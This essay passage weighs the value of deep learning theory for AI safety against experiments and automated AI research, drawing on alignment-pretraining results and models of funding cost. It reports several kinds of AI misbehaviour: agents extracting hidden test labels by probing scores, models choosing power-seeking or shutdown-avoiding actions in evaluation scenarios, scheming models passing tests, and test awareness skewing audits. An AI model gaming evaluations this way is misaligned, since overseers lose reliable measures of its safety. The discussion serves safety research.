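One commenter on the original review argued that deep learning theory is useful even where it fails. In the commenter's view, the theory is now good enough that if it doesn't explain frontier models, the complexity that matters must be in the data. With a worse theory, nobody could tell whether to study the data or the learning process. The commenter compared this to neuroscience, where understanding single neurons shows how much of a brain's complexity must come from how neurons are organised. Physics also separates general properties from particular ones. Very different substances behave like gases, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the details of that piece.

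Chan replied that researchers have known the data must matter since 2016, when an experiment showed that ordinary networks can fit random labels, which by construction carry no information about new examples. The same kind of network generalises well from real labels, so any explanation has to mention what the labels are. Chan added that the learner matters as much as the data, because a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. Chan also asked why we should expect more from a theory of data when a sophisticated theory of learning has been of so little use. Chan would give theorists credit if they had ruled out the learning process as an explanation, but doesn't think they have come close.

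Chan has the stronger argument, because a theory can fall short for many reasons and a general lack of results doesn't show which one applies. Specific failures are more useful. The tangent kernel can't learn features, which showed theorists that a better limit had to include feature learning. According to a comment on Chan's companion post, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, corrections to the tangent kernel leave most of its poor generalisation in place, so theorists needed a different starting point. Kosson and colleagues measured where μP's assumptions stop holding, which led them to the role of weight decay.

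Singular learning theory may be going through something similar. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the theory's predictions already fail to first order, but "in an interesting way", in some simple cases, such as a network that learns modular addition.

In each case the theory made a prediction specific enough to test. Experiments can also settle some of these questions without a theoretical prediction. Patel and Han trained models on old and new datasets with old and new recipes, and found that better data had saved more compute than better recipes.

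### A safety finding made without theory

One of the clearest recent results on how training data affects safety used no theory of learning. Some writers had speculated that a language model trained on many stories about dangerous AI might learn to behave like the AI in them. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens.

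One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with a safe action and a harmful one that would help the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or something similar. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

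| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% looks a little like the result of training for the test, since the team generated about 2,800 documents on good behaviour for each scenario in that column. The improvement was just as large on the held-out scenarios, which had no matching documents, though they cover the same general subject in a two-choice format that the models had practised.

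The difference also remained after identical post-training. With a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with documents about good behaviour. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Adding them lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

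Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, the scenarios measure what a model picks from a list rather than what it would do as an agent, and the extra documents didn't protect the models from emergent misalignment. Despite these gaps, developers can act on the finding now, which they can't do with the LLC.

The experiment also produced effects that the team couldn't explain. A small set of documents late in training had about as much effect as ten times as many spread over the whole run. At one point, the model trained on stories of misbehaviour seemed to become better behaved as training on them continued. Stagewise attribution and patterning are meant to predict such effects of timing, but so far researchers have tested those methods on much simpler behaviours.

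### What experimenters still take from theory

Defenders of theory can rightly reply that every experiment needs a hypothesis, but the hypothesis doesn't have to come from mathematics. Tice and colleagues, for example, credit several essays with inspiring their work. The best example on theory's side is Wang and Murfet's bracket experiment, though its task was tiny. Singular learning theory correctly predicted that near misses would teach networks to count brackets. A sweep would have found this only if someone had thought to include near misses, which seemed likely to do the opposite.

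Simple methods are also often derived from principled ones. Reddy and colleagues built their fast data filter by removing the curvature correction from a more careful method. Kalra and Barkeshli simplified μP by testing a list of changes taken from μP itself. The vector filter is a less convincing example, because a similar method existed before Kowal and colleagues derived it from influence functions. The principled work behind most attribution methods is older statistics.

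Theory could help safety most by warning where a method will fail, but it has been better at explaining failures than at predicting them. Theorists have identified some limits, such as MAGIC's need for smooth training. But experiments uncovered many of the failures that mattered most in practice, including that gradients vanish when predictions are confident and that planted examples are hard to tell from ordinary ones. A few lines of algebra then explained each failure.

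### Comparing the costs

No one has directly compared the costs of the two approaches. Each training run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100 processor. If an hour costs $2.50 to rent, each run would cost $50,000, and the $2.5 million that Timaeus had for 2025 would have paid for about 50 runs. This comparison ignores that Timaeus also spent money on experiments, and that Tice and colleagues used donated supercomputer time, open-source software and a baseline model that O'Brien and colleagues had already trained. It also leaves out the work of the six people who designed the study and wrote it up.

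The difference in time is larger. The signal-propagation papers that μP built on came out about six years before Yang and colleagues used it to tune a version of GPT-3. Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001, and an estimator for neural networks followed 22 years later. Anyone who expects very advanced AI within a few years can't wait that long, though they can use whatever theorists have already finished.

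One commenter on Chan's second post thinks that ignoring theory also slowed the field. Singular learning theory gives a mathematical setting in which very large models need not generalise badly, and the commenter believes that knowing this would have saved theorists years of confusion. That may be true, but engineers kept building large models anyway, so the confusion probably didn't slow them much.

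Theory's one clear cost advantage is that people can reuse a result for free. If a training run costs $50,000, a learning-rate rule that spared a study 20 tuning runs would save $1 million. Using the rule in three such studies would save more than Timaeus's 2025 budget. So far these savings have gone to companies that train large models, not to safety researchers.

### When AI does the research

Automated research has changed these prices a great deal. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine AI agents worked on a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The task is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap that the method recovers:

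$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten measurable problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents proposed training methods and tested each on a small open model with about half an hour of training on one processor. For all ten problems, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Experienced safety researchers had submitted their own ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in each case.

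The team acknowledges that the contest was uneven. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processor that trained the models, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

None of this relied on a theory of how networks learn. The agents did need hypotheses, and they took most of them from published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals followed one existing approach, and their score dropped from 29.4% to 20.7% in a single test without the initial literature review. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference, although assigning each agent a different broad direction had helped considerably in the earlier study. The newer agents may be better at choosing directions for themselves, or the problems may have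 been easier to look up.

Mathematics is becoming cheaper too. Resolution pointed to an AI disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, as a sign that machines could soon do useful theory for alignment. If proofs and experiments both cost almost nothing, the difference in cost matters less than how well each distinguishes real progress from false progress. Resolution claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" for deciding which automated research to pursue. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, not just the cases someone tried in an experiment. But Resolution admits that its theories will describe toy versions of the real problem, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt that an experiment could reduce.

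Its more careful argument is that theory and experiment filter out different mistakes. Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 work, and experiments pass 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. About 9 good and 50 bad ideas survive, so 15% of the survivors work. Suppose a theoretical check then passes 70% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. If its errors are independent of the experiments' errors, the share that work rises to 39%. But if the bad ideas that passed the experiments also pass the theoretical check 80% of the time, the share is 14%, slightly lower than with experiments alone.

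The agents' work has had mixed results on production models. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method, among the more principled they describe, treats the weak model's labels as noisy evidence and uses Bayes' rule to correct them. It gained half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's initial preferences were too weak for the correction to work with. Nothing in the derivation showed that its starting assumption would fail. Chen and colleagues did better by trial and error. They had a Claude Sonnet 5 agent create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% in a behavioural audit of alignment, against 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for that same audit, so the score may overstate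 how good its solution was.

Experimental scores can also be misleading in cruder ways. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the agents learned to extract hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, which none of the researchers had expected.

### Why automated alignment research may mislead

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest AI researchers could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new model is safe. Their argument depends on a distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Raising a benchmark score is a crisp task, while deciding what the benchmark implies about a far more capable model is a fuzzy one, and people may be systematically bad at it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results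 may not extend to fuzzy tasks.

AI could make the errors harder to find. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would think to check for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

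Shared errors matter most when someone combines the results of several papers. Suppose ten papers each test whether a model is scheming. An honest model would pass every test, and a scheming one would pass each with probability one half. If the tests are independent and the model is initially as likely to be scheming as honest, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, although no result was misreported. In most sciences later work would expose the assumption, but here a company might deploy the model first.

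Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to improve supervision, for example by breaking a hard judgement into parts that people can check. The other is to train agents on tasks that people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that they can't. Nobody can confirm directly that it does, because that would require judging the harder tasks, so developers would have to predict how training generalises. They name learning theory as one way to improve such predictions.

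This is the best reason to think that experiments can't fully replace theory, because trial and error works only when someone can tell whether the trial succeeded. The argument comes from interested parties, since two of the paper's four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution. The argument also applies to automated theory. Software can check that a proof is valid, but deciding whether its assumptions describe a real network is a fuzzy task, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

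## What partial results are worth: odds, timing and spillover to capabilities

A funder could agree that theory has produced useful tools and still decline to pay for more of it, because the money has other uses. Comparing those uses means putting the small chance of a complete theory, the by-products and the costs on one scale. Roughly, the net value of a research programme is

$$V = pW + \sum_i c_i B_i - A - H$$

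p is the chance that the programme produces a complete theory, and W is what that theory would be worth. Bᵢ is the expected worth of by-product i, allowing for the chance that it fails or nobody uses it. Its counterfactual share, cᵢ, is the part of that worth that would not exist without the theoretical work. A is the value of the best other use of the money, and H is the harm from making AI more capable sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe.

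Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so the formula can't settle the argument, but it does show which disagreements would change the answer.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented and the units are arbitrary. Suppose a complete theory would be worth 200 and has a 5% chance of arriving, which contributes 10. The by-products are worth 40 in total, the best other use of the money is worth 30, and for now there is no harm from faster capabilities. With a single counterfactual share c for all the by-products,

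$$V = 10 + 40c - 30$$

This is zero when c is one half.

| By-product value that would have appeared anyway | Credit to the programme | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | +20 |
| A quarter | 30 | +10 |
| Half | 20 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 10 | −10 |
| All | 0 | −20 |

In the last row, the complete theory is the only benefit that counts, so the chance of success would have to be 15% instead of 5% for the programme to break even. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% would fund the programme unless more than three quarters of the by-products' value would have appeared anyway. Doubling the odds of full success from 5% to 10% therefore matters as much here as changing that share by 25 percentage points, and people on both sides could easily be wrong about the share by more than that.

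### What others would have found, and what the money would have bought

The counterfactual share and the alternative use are easy to confuse because both involve imagining that the research never happened. The share depends on what everyone else would then have found, while the alternative use is what the funder would have bought with its own money.

Suppose a by-product is a data filter worth 10. If a company would have built the same filter anyway, the programme gets no credit for it. If nobody else would have built it, but spending the same grant on experiments would have produced it, the programme gets full credit and the 10 is added to A. A funder who both denies the programme credit and adds the 10 to A will count a useful filter as a loss of 10. Chan's claim that experiments could have found μP could lead to the same double-counting. The claim lowers μP's counterfactual share if companies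 were going to run those experiments themselves, and raises A if a safety funder would have had to pay for them.

The number of people searching gives some idea of the share. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work full time in that area, which includes singular learning theory. Without this small group, a tool like the local learning coefficient (LLC) might have taken many years to appear, but every company that trains large models has a reason to look for better learning-rate rules. This fits the earlier grading, which credited the theory with making the LLC possible but with only speeding up the arrival of μP.

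### If powerful systems come soon

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

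Their biggest source was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the AI-driven speed-up the group now infers. Forecasts that change this much so quickly could change again, but a funder still has to act on one.

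Multiplying each value by the chance that the result arrives in time adds a deadline to the formula. In the break-even example, 15 of the 40 units of by-products might be a few months away and the other 25 three years away. The chances below are also invented, but they loosely follow these forecasts.

| Item | Value with no deadline | Chance of arriving in time | Value with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
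| Complete theory | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| By-products a few months away, half credited | 7.5 | 90% | 6.8 |
| By-products three years away, half credited | 12.5 | 25% | 3.1 |
| Alternative use, a few months away | −30 | 90% | −27 |
| Total | 0 | | −16.1 |

The near-term by-products rise from a quarter of the programme's benefits to more than 60%, but the programme becomes a worse choice than the alternative because most of its expected benefits come too late. This result depends on the alternative being quick. If the alternative also took three years, it would be worth only 7.5, slightly less than theory.

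Tools that already exist don't count toward the value of a new grant, but the grant can fund work to make them usable, such as testing whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) distinguishes models fine-tuned on subtly harmful data from clean ones. If the deadline is short, this work looks better than starting on a new theorem.

Theorists can reply that AI will speed up their work as well, and Resolution adds that theory has more sources of ground truth than work that tries to raise an experimental score. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-times AI-driven speedup for Anthropic. With the same speedup, three years of theory work would take about 21 months and finish around September 2028, still after the date they think most likely. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) also warns that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Theory would need to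 gain more from automation than capabilities research does, and one plausible reason it might is that computers can check proofs.

A deliberate slowdown in AI development would restore some of the value of slower research. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic has said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That could be long enough to try an existing tool on a real model, but it makes almost no difference to a by-product that needs three years. Timaeus says it has spread its projects so that they produce results across a range of timelines. This is sensible if nobody knows how much time is left, but part of the budget will go to work that turns out to be too slow.

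### Who would use training-data attribution

A by-product that works still does little for safety if nobody applies it to the models that matter. The fullest study of whether anyone would apply such a by-product is *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024), which estimated what it would take to run influence functions on a frontier model and who would want to. Bae also works on attribution methods.

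They concluded that attribution no longer required a prohibitive amount of computation and storage. A company would calculate one gradient for each training sequence, which would take about as much computation in total as one pass of pretraining. It would then compress each gradient to about 16,000 numbers, so 60 billion sequences would need roughly a petabyte of storage. To answer a query, it would search this database for the closest matches. They expected accurate attribution on frontier models to take two to five years from mid-2024, but were mainly unsure how much accuracy the compression would lose.

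The companies have plenty of reasons to want this for themselves. It could help them find the sources of false claims, choose better data and build smaller models that perform as well. But they have little reason to share it, because an attribution tool returns training examples and the training data is secret. Cheng and colleagues give four reasons for the secrecy:

- Well-chosen data is a competitive advantage.
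- Some of it is licensed, and the company has no right to publish it.
- Some of it contains personal information, such as users' chats.
- Publishing it would invite lawsuits over copyright.

They think most companies would therefore use attribution privately, and that governments are very unlikely to force them to give the public access. A US requirement to publish training data, for example, would help Chinese competitors. A company could offer a limited version that searches only public sources, or names a source without showing its text.

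Private use could still make models safer, but outsiders couldn't check whether a company had looked for harmful data or only for data that raised its benchmark scores. The problem is worse for models that nobody outside the company can use. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside auditors with access similar to an employee's. They could run attribution queries without the company publishing any data, which seems more realistic than public access.

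Commercial interest makes adoption more likely but lowers the counterfactual share. Suppose three tools would each be worth 20 if everyone used them. One helps companies make money, so it has a 90% chance of adoption but only a 20% counterfactual share, and is worth 3.6. Another is useful only for audits, so it has a 20% chance of adoption and a 90% counterfactual share, and is also worth 3.6. A tool with 50% for both is worth 5. These numbers are again invented, but they suggest that a safety funder should look for tools that companies would adopt but would not develop themselves.

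Cheng and colleagues expected the social benefits of attribution, such as fact-checking or paying creators, to have only a small effect on large-scale risks. They thought its most promising contribution was to technical safety research, on a par with mechanistic interpretability. They also warned that attribution might increase risk by speeding up capabilities research.

### Spillover to capabilities

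That warning applies to most of the by-products. μP saves compute on hyperparameter tuning, better optimisers train models faster, and attribution helps developers choose data that teaches a skill. Even research meant purely for understanding can contribute to capabilities. Hyena Hierarchy, a 2023 paper proposing a replacement for attention in language models, cites Anthropic's interpretability work on induction heads.

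A better way to train would advance AI capabilities more if progress depends largely on algorithms than if it comes almost entirely from buying more processors. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, according to 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments need so much of it. Knowledge about training is therefore valuable to the companies whose speed worries safety researchers.

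A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. If a by-product cuts the compute needed by a factor f, it then brings capabilities forward by about

$$t = \frac{\ln f}{\ln 6}\ \text{years}$$

By this formula, a 10% saving in compute is worth about three weeks, and halving the compute is worth about four and a half months. Patel and Han's factor of 3.7 for newer model recipes is worth nearly nine months. That factor covers architecture, optimisers, starting weights and hyperparameters together, so μP can account for only part of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that hyperparameters have always been about right, apart from one mistake in scaling up models that was corrected in 2022. If so, μP's part is even smaller. Patel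 and Han's factor of 12 for newer data is worth nearly 17 months, which suggests that attribution has more room to speed up capabilities than tuning rules do, but nobody has shown that attribution produced any of that gain.

Spillover can also weaken regulation, because each gain in training efficiency lets more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that threshold, and Anthropic has called for one ten times lower.

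The harm needs its own counterfactual share. If companies would soon have found μP without theorists, then theorists are responsible for less of the harm as well as less of the benefit. The two shares can differ, though. Companies look much harder for ways to make training cheaper than for ways to detect a backdoor, so theorists are probably responsible for a smaller share of the speed-up than of the safety gains. In the worked example, suppose the spillover does 10 units of harm, but companies would have caused 8 of them anyway. H is then 2, and the programme breaks even at a counterfactual share of 55% for the benefit, instead of 50%. If theorists were responsible for all 10 units, it would need 75%.

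Economists can include spillover from safety research to capabilities in larger economic models. In one variant of the model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), extra computing power for safety research speeds up capabilities, with a strength of 0.2. That number is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured it for deep learning theory.

Defenders of theory can also answer that some by-products favour safety much more than others. A detector that flags abnormal outputs does little to help a company train a stronger model, while a learning-rate rule helps with almost nothing else. Data attribution falls between the two, because a developer can use it to find which examples taught a model to deceive or which ones taught it to code. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should use attribution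 to plan pretraining, but acknowledges that a map from data to abilities could also guide targeted poisoning or concentrate harmful skills.

Some gains in capability are also more dangerous than others. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered post-training together, and that misalignment scores in an automated audit fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan argues that flawed rewards in reinforcement learning are a greater danger than a strong pretrained model. If so, μP's spillover may do less harm than that of a tool that made reinforcement learning more powerful. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have lowered its score. Stronger pretrained models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

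Researchers can limit spillover by withholding results. When Timaeus launched, it acknowledged that progress in singular learning theory might speed up capabilities in the medium term. When asked about publication, it said that it did not publish by default and would decide project by project. But other safety researchers can't use or check an unpublished tool, so secrecy lowers B as well as H.

### Can by-products justify anything?

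A research programme that employs clever people for long enough will produce something useful. If its supporters can choose afterwards which results to count, they could use by-products to justify almost any research, including research that met none of its goals.

Suppose an ordinary programme starts 20 projects, each with a 10% chance of producing a useful tool. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. For a programme twice as good, with a 20% chance per project, it is 99%. Knowing that a programme has produced at least one useful tool therefore barely helps us tell which kind it is. If the programme named one project in advance and that project succeeded, the odds that it was the better programme would double.

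One response, from a commenter on Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. This may be right, but it is an argument for the first term of the formula, a small chance of something enormous. The case for by-products was meant for people who don't want to bet on that chance, and it can't persuade them if the by-products' benefits are just as unpredictable.

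The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed a network's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that this was a mistake and that it learned far more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now asks whether success on any test task would change its mind about progress towards the final goal, and it develops new methods only after simple ones have failed.

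For deep learning theory, the following commitments would answer most of the objection, provided that researchers made them before starting work:

1. Name the by-product, the safety task it should improve, the score that would count as success, and a date.
2. Name the simplest competing method, and give it the same total budget.
3. Ask outsiders to estimate how likely it is that somebody else would produce the tool by that date.
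4. Measure how much the tool improves general capabilities as well as safety.
5. Publish the result of every project on the list, including the failures, or at least report it to the funder if publication would be risky.
6. Say which results would lead the programme to stop or change direction.

Matlin and colleagues have come closest to making such a commitment. They say their position fails if selection rules learned from attribution don't beat less compute-intensive filters on new data at equal total compute. That total includes the compute used to discover the rules, and competing methods may use the same amount to train on more data or try different mixtures. They point out that even IF-Guide's success at reducing toxicity leaves open whether attribution meets this standard, because nobody has compared IF-Guide, with its influence calculations included in the total, against a lightweight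 classifier that scores individual tokens.

Timaeus aimed to complete its first projects on two questions by April 2025. One was whether singular learning theory can distinguish memorised test answers from real generalisation, and the other was how far someone could compress a model's weights in order to steal them. These targets specified a subject and a date, but no score to reach or competing method to compare against, so Timaeus could complete a project without showing that the theory had helped.

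Resolution is harder to hold to account for its plans. In the launch post, Hoogland and the other founders candidly describe a portfolio of bets "all of which could fail". Resolution also says it will use its grant either to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard. Finding a real obstacle would be valuable, since it might persuade developers to slow down. But if Resolution can count failure as a result, it needs to say beforehand what a useful failure would look like. The announced grant conditions don't require any of the tools to work.
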